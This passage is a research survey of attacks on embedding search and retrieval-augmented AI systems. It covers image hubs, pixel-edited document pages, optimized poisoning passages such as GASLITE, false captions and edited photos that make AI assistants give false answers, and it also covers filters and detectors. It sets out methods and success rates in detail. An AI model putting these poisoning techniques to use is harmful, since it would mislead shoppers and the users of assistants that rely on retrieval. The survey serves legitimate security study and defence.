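Two random texts have a similarity of 0.219, so the expected similarity between a text and the texts' common centre is √0.219 ≈ 0.47, close to the measured 0.454. Texts that are only slightly similar to each other are much more similar to their common centre.

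When the query is a picture, the hub loses most of this advantage, because the other pictures in the index are already in the same region as the query. The formula gives a similarity of √0.292 ≈ 0.54 for a hub at the exact centre of the pictures, and a photo of the right object may well be more similar to the query than that. Zhang and colleagues tested this by searching an index of 200 bird photos, one for each species, with 5,724 other bird photos. The hub ranked first for only 5.5% of queries on ImageBind and 4.1% on a transformer version of OpenCLIP, an open implementation of CLIP.

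The hub was still in the first ten for 87.7% and 90.7% of queries, but ten results made up 5% of the index. In a larger index with many photos of each species, the correct matches alone could fill the first ten places. Hubs ranked first more often on two encoders that were worse at recognizing birds, for 13.3% of queries on AudioCLIP and 20.0% on OpenCLIP's convolutional version.

### Query normalization and hubs for one subject

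An operator can look for items that match too many queries and lower their scores. Query normalization does this with a bank of typical queries. If an item has similarity s to the current query, and b₁ to b_K are its highest similarities to queries in the bank, its new score is

exp(β × s) / (exp(β × b₁) + … + exp(β × b_K))

where β controls the strength of the correction. The version that Zhang and colleagues tested makes this correction only when the top result also appears among the top results for at least one query in the bank.

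Suppose β is 20 and K is 3 (all numbers in this example are invented). A hub has a similarity of 0.39 to the query and 0.40, 0.39 and 0.38 to the closest queries in the bank, so its new score is about 0.33. The right photo has a similarity of 0.31 to the query, but only 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02 to the closest queries in the bank, so its new score is about 42 and it now outranks the hub.

This correction is much less effective against a hub that targets one subject, the kind a seller would normally want. Zhang and colleagues made some hubs for captions containing a particular word and others for clusters of captions with similar meanings, and tested them on ImageBind at 16/255. The figures are the percentage of captions for which the hub ranked first.

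| Hub's target | Targeted captions | Other captions | Targeted captions, normalized | Other captions, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All captions | 85.1 | – | 0.0 | – |
| Captions with one word | 28.6 | 0.2 | 22.9 | 0.0 |
| Captions with similar meanings | 100.0 | 8.6 | 95.3 | 0.1 |

A hub for one subject can avoid the correction because it isn't especially similar to most queries in the bank. Hubs aimed at captions with similar meanings worked better than hubs aimed at captions that share a word, probably because captions that share a word such as "car" can describe very different scenes.

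The 100% figure may be too high for a real attack, because the attackers appear to have used the same captions to make and test the hubs. But when they made the hubs from other collections, hubs for similar meanings still ranked first for 71.6% to 96.7% of the matching MS COCO captions. So a seller who can guess roughly how shoppers describe a product would not need their exact queries.

Normalization can take a lot of work to maintain. The operator has to update the calculations after every upload, because a new hub goes uncorrected until the next update. With a faster version that used only part of the bank, hubs aimed at all captions ranked first in only 3.3% of searches but still appeared in the top ten in 45.2%.

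The operator could instead use a program to find hubs and remove them. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, built such a program and tested it on hubs made with Zhang and colleagues' objective. They planted ten hubs in each of two image indexes of about 5,000 items. The program's shortlist of ten suspicious items for review contained nine of the ten hubs, and a shortlist of 20 contained all ten.

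Hubs for one subject were again harder to find. In one test, ten planted hubs competed for places on the shortlist with 15 harmless items that matched many queries, and none of the hubs made the list. The program found all ten when it used only queries about the target subject, but an operator doesn't know which subject an attacker will choose and would have to check many subjects.

Habler and colleagues optimized embeddings directly and did not make the corresponding pictures or texts. Their experiment therefore confirms that the objective produces hubs, but not that a small pixel edit can move an image's embedding to the same positions. They also planted five hubs in a text index and found them all, but did not show that anyone could write a passage with such an embedding.

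Operators can use the more resistant encoders mentioned earlier. They can also have a generative model redraw each uploaded image, but Zhang, Jha and colleagues note that this assumes the attacker can't fool the generator too.

### When the attacker does not have the encoder

Edits computed on one encoder usually work on another only if the two are closely related. ImageBind builds on the transformer version of CLIP, and AudioCLIP on the convolutional version. In the 2023 experiments with a single target phrase, edits transferred 88% to 100% of the time within each of these families, and at most 1% of the time from one family to the other. Zhang, Jha and colleagues then computed edits on both versions of OpenCLIP at once, and these worked on ImageBind 100% of the time and on AudioCLIP 90% of the time. An attacker can therefore target a system without knowing which of the two families it uses.

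The AudioCLIP results come from a partly trained version of the model that was still close to CLIP. Edits did not transfer to the fully trained version, so further training of a public encoder may be enough to stop some attacks.

Hubs transferred less reliably. In the four-encoder test described earlier, they ranked first for about 76% of queries on two targets, ImageBind and OpenCLIP's transformer version. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how similar the encoders' designs are. That can't be the whole explanation, because the hubs ranked first for only 0.2% of queries on AudioCLIP, even though the three encoders used to compute them included its close relative, OpenCLIP's convolutional version. Edits for a single phrase had transferred from that model to AudioCLIP 88% of the time.

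One possible reason is that the other two encoders were both transformers, so the optimization may have favoured transformers. The greater difficulty of winning thousands of searches may also contribute.

Attackers don't need a similar encoder if the target system lets them submit pictures and read the embeddings. With up to 100,000 trial queries per picture and a budget of 16/255, a random search matched pictures to a chosen phrase 98% of the time on ImageBind and 100% on AudioCLIP. The same method did poorly on hubs, which ranked first for at most 5% of searches, because changing a picture's closest label takes less similarity than ranking first. When the random search stopped, the altered pictures had an average similarity to the chosen phrase of 0.26 on ImageBind and 0.16 on AudioCLIP, about the same as an ordinary photo has to its own label. In a search index, they would still face strong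 competition from genuine photos.

Zhang, Jha and colleagues also attacked Titan, an embedding service that Amazon offered before the Nova model mentioned earlier. A random search for edits succeeded on 30% of 50 pictures. Starting the search from edits computed on public encoders raised this to 42%. At Amazon's price, this took about 18,000 trial queries and $1.08 per picture, which a seller could easily afford for one product photo. But the test checked only which label was closest to each picture, so fewer of these pictures might have topped a real search.

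The closest thing to a test on a working search system used an example image-search application published by Pinecone, a company that sells a database for embeddings. Zhang and colleagues computed hubs on the transformer version of OpenCLIP and added them to the application's index of bird photos. The application uses a variant of CLIP that the researchers could not inspect. The hubs ranked first for 7.5% of queries and appeared in the top five for 31.7%.

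The paper describes these results as comparable to those in its own simulated systems. This is true for first place, which hubs took for 4.1% of queries in the simulated OpenCLIP system. But the simulated hubs appeared in the first five for 61.0% of queries, about twice as often as in the application. The application was also a weaker search system, ranking the right bird first only 25.4% of the time, compared with 59.5% for OpenCLIP. The test shows that hubs can work on an encoder the attacker has never seen, at least when a closely related encoder is public. It used image queries, so it doesn't show how often a hub would rank first in a text search on such a system.

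### Written pages stored as pictures

Search over reports, manuals and other PDF files used to depend on extracting their text. Visual document retrieval skips this step and embeds a picture of each page, which preserves tables, charts and layout. This method also lets an attacker change how a page ranks without changing any of its words.

Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, tested this on a collection of 1,000 pages about artificial intelligence, with 100 queries. They altered one page at a time, using a budget of 8/255 and 250 gradient steps. Each edit was meant to make the page rank first and to make a model that reads the page give an answer of the attacker's choice. They tried three encoders: CLIP-L, a large version of the original CLIP, and ColPali and GME, newer models whose training included document pages.

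The table shows how often the altered page ranked first when the attacker had the models' parameters. The ranges cover three different answering models.

| Target | CLIP-L (%) | ColPali (%) | GME (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 100 | 40–60 | 60–80 |
| Two unrelated queries | 100 | 50–60 | 40–50 |
| Five similar queries | 80–88 | 12–20 | 20–24 |
| All queries | 90–98 | 0 | 0 |

The one-query figures come from only five starting pages, so 60% means three pages. They also understate the risk, because the page appeared in the first five results at least 80% of the time on every encoder. In a second collection, of company reports, every one-query attack reached first place on all three encoders. The universal attack, which targeted all queries, ranked first in that collection for 71% to 73% of queries on CLIP-L, 4% to 5% on ColPali and none on GME. ColPali had resisted the universal attack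 completely in the first collection.

Paraphrasing the query with a language model offered little protection on CLIP-L or GME. Pages altered to target the original query still ranked first every time on CLIP-L, and GME's results barely changed. On ColPali, the success rate fell from 60% to 20%, or from three of five pages to one.

When the attackers computed an edit on other encoders, the page never reached the first five results. Computing it on several encoders that included the target worked better, but not as well as attacking the target alone. For a single query, an edit computed this way ranked the page first in all five attempts on CLIP-L, two of five on ColPali and none on GME. An attacker who doesn't know which page encoder a company uses would therefore have little chance with this method. But CLIP-L is easy to guess because it is so widely used, with 7.2 million downloads in a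 single month of 2025.

### Whether people would notice an altered page

Shereen and colleagues call the altered pages almost indistinguishable from the originals, but this is their own judgement. Noise is easier to see on plain white, which covers most of a typical page, so a limit on pixel changes that suits photographs may be too loose for pages. There is also some doubt about the size of the edits, because the paper gives 8/255 as the maximum change but its printed formula limits each step, not the total.

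In the other pixel experiments in this section, researchers also relied on pixel budgets or their own inspection of the pictures instead of measuring how often viewers noticed the edits. The one-step change that matched a photo to a chosen phrase is still the strongest case for an imperceptible edit, because separate experiments with viewers suggest that people miss changes of that size.

Shereen and colleagues also left open whether their edits would survive ordinary processing, such as compression. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) offers indirect evidence from a test that altered figures in scientific papers to raise the scores given by AI reviewers. PGD edits raised scores by an average of 12.2 points, and by 8.9 points after resizing and JPEG compression, which the attackers hadn't prepared for. Search is a different task, so processing could weaken edits to an indexed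 page by more or less than this.

### Why ColPali and GME resisted universal edits

Shereen and colleagues suspect that the modality gap made CLIP-L vulnerable. In their two-dimensional plot of the embeddings, CLIP-L's queries and pages formed separate clusters, while those of ColPali and GME were mixed. If queries lie among the pages that answer them, no single position is close to all the queries and far from competing pages.

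This fits the difference between text and image queries in the hub experiments, but the evidence is limited. A two-dimensional map can distort distances between embeddings with hundreds of dimensions. The three encoders also differ in size, training and quality. Before the attack, CLIP-L ranked a correct page first for only 21% of queries, compared with 67% for ColPali and 58% for GME. An altered page may outrank other pages more easily in CLIP-L simply because CLIP-L gives the correct pages weak scores.

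ColPali's way of comparing a query with a page accounts for part of its resistance. It stores many vectors for each page, one for each small area, and produces one vector for each token in the query. For every query token, it finds the most similar page vector, then adds up these similarities:

score = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · pⱼ)

A page that contains every important word in the query can score well on each token. An altered page has to imitate all those matches, and a universal edit has to do so for many different queries. When Shereen and colleagues replaced the maximum in the scoring rule with an average, the universal edit went from ranking first for 0% of queries to 25%. But GME, which uses a single vector per page, also resisted the edit, so the scoring rule can't be the only cause of resistance.

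The amount each pixel is allowed to change may also matter. Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025) set no limit on it in *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, and ran 3,000 gradient steps. They used about 30,000 training queries and tested the altered pages on 3,610 new queries, in an index of about 1.2 million Wikipedia pages. On ColPali, a single altered page ranked first for 10.3% of queries and in the top ten for 26.4%. On DSE, a page encoder that produces one vector per page, it ranked first for 11.8% and in the top ten for 41.9%.

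Universal edits can therefore work against ColPali, but these pages were visibly distorted. Even without a pixel limit, the attack didn't always carry over to other collections. Zhuang and colleagues tested their page on what appears to be the same set of pages about artificial intelligence that Shereen and colleagues used. It reached ColPali's top five results for 12% of queries, compared with 5% to 6% for the edits limited to 8/255. On two other collections, it reached the top five for less than 1%.

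Known queries were much easier to target. Zhuang and colleagues made ten groups of ten similar queries and altered pages that were irrelevant to all of them. Every altered page ranked first for every query in its group. One page still ranked in the top five for all its target queries when the attackers updated only 0.5% to 1% of the pixel values at each step. Updating so few values at a time makes the changes less conspicuous, but it isn't equivalent to a small pixel budget, because it doesn't limit the size of the changes and different pixels can change at different steps.

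It is unclear how far these results apply to current encoders. *Inverting Multi-Vector Visual Document Indices* (2026) uses two newer page encoders, Tomoro-ColQwen3-8B and ColQwen3.5-4.5B, but it studies how to recover pages from their stored vectors, not how to change their rank. The pixel experiments above don't include Google's Gemini Embedding 2 or Amazon's Nova model. If the modality gap is the main weakness, an operator could roughly gauge a new encoder's exposure by checking whether the right items score clearly higher than a point at the centre of typical queries.

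### Putting readable words in the picture

Page encoders can read words in a picture, so attackers can target them without gradients. Shereen and colleagues described the search system to two commercial models, gave them a target query and a false answer, and asked for an image that would rank first. The image didn't have to look like a document page. The successful images contained visible text, which Shereen and colleagues believe the encoders read.

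Images from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first for the target query in all five attempts on CLIP-L and GME, and in three of five on ColPali. Images from OpenAI's GPT-5 ranked first in two of five attempts on CLIP-L, two on GME and one on ColPali. Gemini's images did at least as well as the pixel edits on all three encoders, even though the attacker didn't have the encoders' parameters. But they were much worse at matching several queries at once. Images requested to match five similar queries ranked first only 1% of the time, and images meant to match every query never ranked first.

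## Testing both kinds of index with edits people can see

A seller who writes their own product description has no original text to preserve, so they can add whole sentences as long as the description doesn't make moderators or shoppers suspicious. This freedom helps a text attacker more than an image attacker, who can already make changes that people miss.

### A few passages against thousands of queries

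Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, tested how many searches an attacker could disrupt by adding a few passages to a text index. To make each passage, they started with a random one from the index and replaced its tokens one at a time, for 5,000 steps. At each step, they used HotFlip's swap rule to shortlist 100 replacements for one token, ran the encoder on each, and kept the one that brought the passage closest to a batch of training queries. To make several passages, they grouped similar queries and made one passage per group. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) notes that the attack assumes access to a complete set of training queries, which an outsider may not have.

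They then searched about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages with 3,452 new questions. The table shows the percentage of questions for which at least one of the attacker's 50-token passages appeared in the first 20 results.

| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2 | 98.1 | 99.4 |
| Contriever-MS (Contriever with further training) | 0.5 | 52.5 | 80.9 |
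| ANCE | 1.0 | 14.7 | 34.3 |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0 | 10.6 | 28.3 |
| DPR, trained on one dataset | 0.0 | 3.8 | 18.8 |

With 500 passages, which made up less than 0.02% of the index, the attack succeeded on at least half of the questions for every retriever in the table.

These retrievers rank passages by the dot product, without dividing by the lengths of the vectors. A passage whose vector has length 3 and a cosine similarity of 0.4 to the query therefore scores 1.2, and beats a correct passage whose vector has length 1 and a similarity of 0.9. Contriever was so vulnerable because the attack could produce passages with unusually long vectors. When Zhong and colleagues capped the vector lengths, the attack's success rate with 50 passages fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, while the share of ordinary questions with a correct passage in the first 20 results fell only from 56.7% to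 53.4%.

They also attacked ColBERT, which scores passages the way ColPali scores pages. Fifty passages of 50 tokens reached the first 20 results for 11.5% of questions. Lengthening the passages to 250 tokens raised this to 20.1%, probably because a longer passage can match more of the words in each query.

Including a message made the attack harder. On Contriever, a single passage succeeded for 84.2% of questions, but for only 11.7% when it had to begin with a fixed sentence promoting a conspiracy theory. An altered photo has an advantage here, because the pixel edit leaves the product visible and takes up no extra space. In a text, the reader sees the string that raises its rank alongside the message.

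### Ten passages for one subject

A seller rarely needs to rank high for every query. Ben-Tov and Sharif chose eight subjects, including iPhones, mortgages and Harry Potter, and wrote a negative statement about each. They added a 100-token string to each statement, optimized the string using half of the real queries on that subject, and tested it on the other half. The index contained 8.8 million passages.

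Their method, GASLITE, aims at the average of the query embeddings, as the image hubs did. It makes HotFlip's estimates more reliable by averaging the gradient over 50 slightly different versions of the string, and it can change 20 tokens in each round. It also rejects strings whose tokens would change when converted to text and back. For example, the tokens "bi" and "ke" spell "bike", which the model may read as a single token. This is the text equivalent of an edit that disappears when pixel values are rounded to whole numbers. Zhong and colleagues' method doesn't check for this. When Ben-Tov and Sharif used that method to target single queries, the passage reached the top ten every time on four retrievers but only 27% of the time on another, mainly because the check was missing.

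GASLITE takes much more computation than a pixel attack. Its 100 rounds need 5,000 gradient evaluations and up to 256,000 further runs of the encoder, or roughly 90 times the work of a 1,000-step pixel attack if each run takes the same amount of computation. But the text encoders are small. In one comparison, Ben-Tov and Sharif allowed each method 4,000 seconds per passage on a consumer graphics card, and a determined seller could easily do the same.

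The next table gives the percentage of new queries for which at least one of the attacker's passages reached the top ten. In the last column, the attacker targeted queries on all subjects.

| Retriever | Ranks by | One subject, 1 passage | One subject, 10 passages | All subjects, 100 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Dot product | 99.9 | 100.0 | 93.6 |
| Contriever-MS | Dot product | 99.2 | 99.9 | 53.9 |
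| Arctic | Cosine | 51.4 | 79.0 | 18.6 |
| E5 | Cosine | 42.6 | 70.4 | 9.5 |
| ANCE | Dot product | 29.2 | 61.0 | 12.9 |
| mMPNet | Dot product | 24.7 | 55.6 | 5.7 |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 17.0 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 12.4 | 37.9 | 0.9 |
| aMPNet | Cosine | 5.0 | 26.5 | 0.5 |

Ten passages, about one in every 880,000, reached the top ten for most queries on six of the nine retrievers. When the attacker knew the exact query, a single passage ranked first every time on all nine. Results were similar for newer encoders built on language models, although one, Stella, was slightly more resistant.

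Attacks were least effective against MiniLM and aMPNet when the attacker knew only the subject. Ben-Tov and Sharif link resistance to how widely a model spreads its embeddings. E5 gives even unrelated texts high similarity scores, so a passage at the centre of the queries is close to all of them. MiniLM spreads texts more evenly, so an attacker needs more passages to cover the same queries. This is a correlation across a few models, so training a model to spread its embeddings might not make it safer.

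A single passage aimed at all subjects almost never reached the top ten on most retrievers. The visibly distorted page described earlier reached the top ten for more than a quarter of queries on two encoders, although its index was smaller and it didn't have to contain a message. The difference is large, but the two results come from different models and collections.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also calculated how well the attack would do if a passage's embedding could be exactly at the centre of the target queries' embeddings. For queries on one subject, the attack's actual passages achieved most of this ideal success rate on every retriever. Having to use whole tokens therefore reduced the attack's success fairly little, at least when the string could be nonsense. Adding more passages would help the attacker more than a better search method would.

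They also ran a test that closely resembles the seller's problem, adding ten passages promoting an invented phone brand to an index that already contained 200 new passages promoting real brands. For new queries about buying a phone, the plain promotional text never reached the top ten. With optimized strings attached, it reached the top ten for 76.2% of the queries, close to the 75.0% for passages mentioning the iPhone. But the plain text was a joke about a phone that deletes its owner's photos, and it answered none of the shoppers' questions. A seller with well-written copy would probably reach the top ten for some queries without the strings, and so gain less from adding them.

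### Keywords and hidden text

Keyword search responds differently to the same kind of attack. A common scoring formula, BM25, gives diminishing returns for repetition. With typical settings and a description of average length, a query word that occurs f times contributes

importance of the word × 2.2 × f / (f + 1.2)

Under BM25, one mention of "bicycle" adds 1.0 times the word's importance to a description's score, two mentions add 1.38 times, and ten add 1.96 times. Repetition can never raise this above 2.2 times, and BM25 also lowers the scores of long descriptions.

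Zhong and colleagues tried to write passages that score well under BM25 for many queries at once. The best passage for one group of queries was the word "what" repeated 50 times, because the queries had little else in common. None of their 50 passages reached the top 20 results for any question, and neither did the passages computed for Contriever.

Someone who knows what shoppers will type can still manipulate keyword search. A bicycle seller, for example, can put "red bicycle" in the description without any computation. The formula limits how far this raises the description above honest advertisements that use the same words, but it doesn't keep a false advertisement out of the results.

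Repeating the query works on embedding search too. Ben-Tov and Sharif filled the space after their message with copies of the target query, and the passage reached the top ten for 31% to 96% of queries, depending on the retriever. The method usually failed when they used sample queries on a subject and tested the passage on other queries about that subject, so an attacker who can guess only the subject needs a more elaborate method.

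Web publishers can also hide the repeated words, for example by making them the same colour as the background. Google's spam policies prohibit hidden text and keyword stuffing, and Google can lower the rank of pages that break these rules or remove them from the results. Unlike the encoding edits described earlier, hidden text adds words and leaves the visible ones unchanged. If an embedding index takes its text from the page's code, an attacker could hide one of GASLITE's strings in the same way. The operator can prevent this by indexing only the text the page displays. An index made from pictures of pages also blocks it, because words that exactly match their background don't change the pixels.

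### Text that ranks high for a photo

Some image-text systems accept a photo as the query and return texts, for example when a shopper photographs a bicycle to find listings for similar ones. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a text unrelated to the photo could rank high in such a search. They put a few optimized tokens in front of the text and added the result to an index of 25,000 captions. They used embeddings from a version of OpenCLIP.

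| Tokens added | Text ranks first (%) | Text is in the first five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | 100 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 |

The attack samples many token strings, finds the ones that bring the text closest to the query, and makes their tokens more likely in the next sample. The attacker needs only a way to obtain embeddings for trial texts, not gradients.

Chang and colleagues suggest that the attack works so well because photos have low similarity to their correct captions. The same weakness let image hubs outrank the right photos, but here the attacker controls a text. Adding image search to a system can therefore expose its texts to a new kind of query. The test used only 20 photos, so 40% is eight photos, and the perfect scores may not hold for a larger sample or a newer encoder.

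### Photos with a false detail

Someone who wants to mislead people about a bicycle can start with a photo of one, which already has a good chance of ranking high. The attacker then only has to change a detail so that the photo still matches the search. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automated this approach to attack AI assistants that answer questions from retrieved images.

Suppose the question is how many toes a rooster has. The attacker finds a photo of a rooster and chooses a wrong answer. One AI model writes instructions for changing the foot, an image editor carries them out, and another model checks whether the new picture supports the wrong answer. Liang and colleagues obtained usable pictures for 4,416 of 6,046 questions (73%), with one attempt per question. The edits included changes to colours, signs, shapes and the number of objects.

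They tested 1,260 of the pictures by adding them to indexes of ordinary photos from the MSCOCO and Flickr30k collections. These are the percentages that ranked first for their questions when the system compared text and image embeddings directly:

| Encoder | 1,000 MSCOCO photos | 30,000 MSCOCO photos | 30,000 Flickr30k photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 88.65 | 66.75 | 70.87 |
| SigLIP | 92.62 | 76.75 | 75.24 |
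| Qwen3-VL-Embedding | 94.60 | 84.05 | 87.70 |

Other systems have a model write a caption for each photo and then search the captions. With 30,000 photos, the altered photos ranked first in 57.2% to 88.0% of these searches, depending on the captioning model and the collection. The captions often described the rooster but left out its foot, so they matched the question without revealing the edit.

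These rates don't measure how often the teapot seller would succeed. The altered pictures were relevant before they were altered, and they competed with general photos, few of which would have answered such specific questions. The attack would be harder against an index that already held several good photos of roosters. The newest encoder also ranked the altered pictures first most often, probably because it was best at matching photos to questions. Improving ordinary search accuracy may therefore make this attack easier.

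In a sample of 180 pairs, 98.9% of the altered pictures had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to their originals, so the edits moved most embeddings only moderately. Testing the originals in the same indexes would show how far the edits lowered the pictures' rank.

Text attackers can do the same thing. Changing "now" to "not" in a product description, as in the earlier example, may barely affect its rank. This attack falls outside the definition of an adversarial edit because it changes what people see. The search system finds an item relevant to the query, but its content is false.

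### False captions on genuine photos

Many image indexes also use captions, tags or alternative text, the description that a web page supplies for people who can't see a picture. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, left the photos unchanged and altered only this text. They considered systems that combine two similarities:

score = α × (similarity of query and photo) + (1 − α) × (similarity of query and caption)

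The caption can easily dominate this score. In the ImageBind measurements given earlier, the average similarity between a photo and its own caption was only 0.31, but a caption that copies the query has a similarity of 1 to it. Suppose α is 0.5, and the right photo has a similarity of 0.31 to the query and its caption has a similarity of 0.60. The total score is about 0.46. An unrelated photo with a similarity of 0.01 scores about 0.51 if its caption copies the query, so it ranks higher.

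A program that compares photos with their captions could catch such an obvious mismatch. Edemacu and Shokri therefore had a language model write several false captions for each photo, discarded those that were too dissimilar to the photo, and chose the remaining one that was closest to the query. They tested the attack on two sets of questions, using the first result for MultimodalQA and the first two for WebQA:

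| Encoder | False caption retrieved, MultimodalQA (%) | False caption retrieved, WebQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 40.4 | 89.1 |
| FLAVA | 38.3 | 89.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 43.5 | 94.1 |
| SigLIP | 86.5 | 11.4 |

The WebQA figures are higher partly because returning two results gives the false caption an extra chance to appear. On MultimodalQA, the false entry seems to have competed mainly with the genuine entry for the same photo. With CLIP, one of these two entries ranked first for nearly every question, and the false one did so about four times in ten. SigLIP's results are harder to interpret because it found the right entries only about 15% of the time even before the attack.

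This attack shows how an image index can be more exposed even if its image encoder has no weakness. A seller whose pixel edits don't survive recompression may still be able to edit the caption, and cleaning the photo won't undo that edit.

### What the attacker has to know

These attacks differ greatly in how much access they require:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Success on other models |
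|---|---|---|
| Nonsense passage computed on one text encoder | The encoder's parameters and sample queries | Below 0.5% on a similar model, none on others |
| Message followed by the query | The exact query | Top ten for 31% to 96% of queries on nine retrievers |
| A few tokens before a text, for a photo query | The photo and the encoder's embeddings | Not tested with photo queries |
| Photo with a false detail | The question, a relevant photo and an image editor | First for 67% to 88% of questions on three encoders |
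| False caption | The question, a photo and a language model | Retrieved for 11% to 94% of questions on four encoders |

Attacks that rely on what a text or picture means work on many models, because every good encoder is built to match meaning. Strings computed for one encoder exploit its peculiarities and mostly fail on others. Zhong and colleagues' passages didn't transfer even from Contriever to the further-trained version of it. Image hubs transferred better between closely related encoders, but the attackers computed each hub on three encoders at once, while Zhong and colleagues computed their passages on a single model.

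An attacker often doesn't need transfer, because many systems use a public encoder. One such encoder, MiniLM, had more than 300 million downloads by February 2025, and OpenWebUI, a popular chat application that can search a user's documents, uses it by default. Ben-Tov and Sharif took ten passages already computed for MiniLM and inserted them into the text of the Harry Potter books. OpenWebUI then split the books into chunks, which often mixed the passages with genuine text. For 65% of 20 new questions, the three results passed to the chatbot still included at least one of the attacker's passages. When they added only the plain message, this happened for 5%.

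Passages can also work on collections that the attacker hasn't seen. On Contriever, 50 passages made from Wikipedia questions reached the first 20 results for 94.1% of finance questions and 69.6% of searches for counterarguments. An attacker who knows the encoder may therefore not need the index or a sample of its users' queries. These figures are probably too high for other encoders, because Contriever is unusually weak.

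### Filters, moderators and readers

A simple perplexity filter can catch most nonsense strings. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, so nonsense scores high. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, could separate their passages from genuine ones almost perfectly. Ben-Tov and Sharif removed every passage with a higher perplexity than every genuine passage, which stopped most of GASLITE's ordinary passages on E5.

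They then adapted the attack in three ways. One version added a penalty for high perplexity, another chose replacements only from tokens that GPT-2 considered likely, and the third shortened the string from 100 tokens to ten. All three got past the filter often enough to keep most of the attack's success. Shortening works partly because perplexity is an average over the whole passage, so ordinary text can keep it low despite a few strange words. A stricter filter would catch more attacks but also remove some genuine passages, and product catalogues contain plenty of odd text.

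Text that gets past the filter may still not convince a reader. One of the short strings is "So wizard tickets ideally ages Radcliffe trilogy typically 194 movies". A more fluent passage has proper sentences but contains the claim that Harry Potter has not been in any books. A moderator would probably reject both, but a shopper skimming a product page might take them for a bad translation. Modern language models can write far better prose, and they could also serve as stricter filters than GPT-2.

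Some attackers avoid strange strings by replacing a few words in a genuine document with synonyms. PRADA, a method from 2022, trains a copy of the target ranking model from its search results and uses the copy's gradients to choose replacements meant to raise the document's rank for a particular query and keep the text natural. Success rates for these attacks aren't comparable with those for inserted passages. The rates for synonym attacks are based on how many altered documents move up, while Zhong and colleagues and Ben-Tov and Sharif count how many searches return an inserted passage.

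Operators can also look for unusually long vectors, which exposed many adversarial passages on retrievers that use the dot product. Ben-Tov and Sharif adapted GASLITE to keep the vectors shorter. On Contriever-MS, its passages then reached the top ten for 9.6% of queries with the filter, compared with nearly 100% without it. The filter is therefore useful, but it doesn't help retrievers that use cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on vector length.

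Filters did worse against the altered photos. Liang and colleagues ran 180 of them through an image-forgery detector, which blocked seven. They also had a model caption each picture, then checked the captions for hidden instructions and false claims, which blocked 41. The same text checks blocked every attack that relied on written instructions and many that stated false facts. This suggests that false statements are easier to catch in text than in pictures. But the checks covered only the captions, and a model given the pictures and the likely questions might do better.

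The false captions were also hard to filter because they were about as similar to the photos as genuine captions were. A mismatch check strict enough to catch them would also reject many genuine entries. Rephrasing the queries changed the retrieval rates by no more than 1.3 percentage points. A moderator who checked the facts could reject a false caption or a rooster with the wrong number of toes, but someone who didn't already know the facts might not suspect either.
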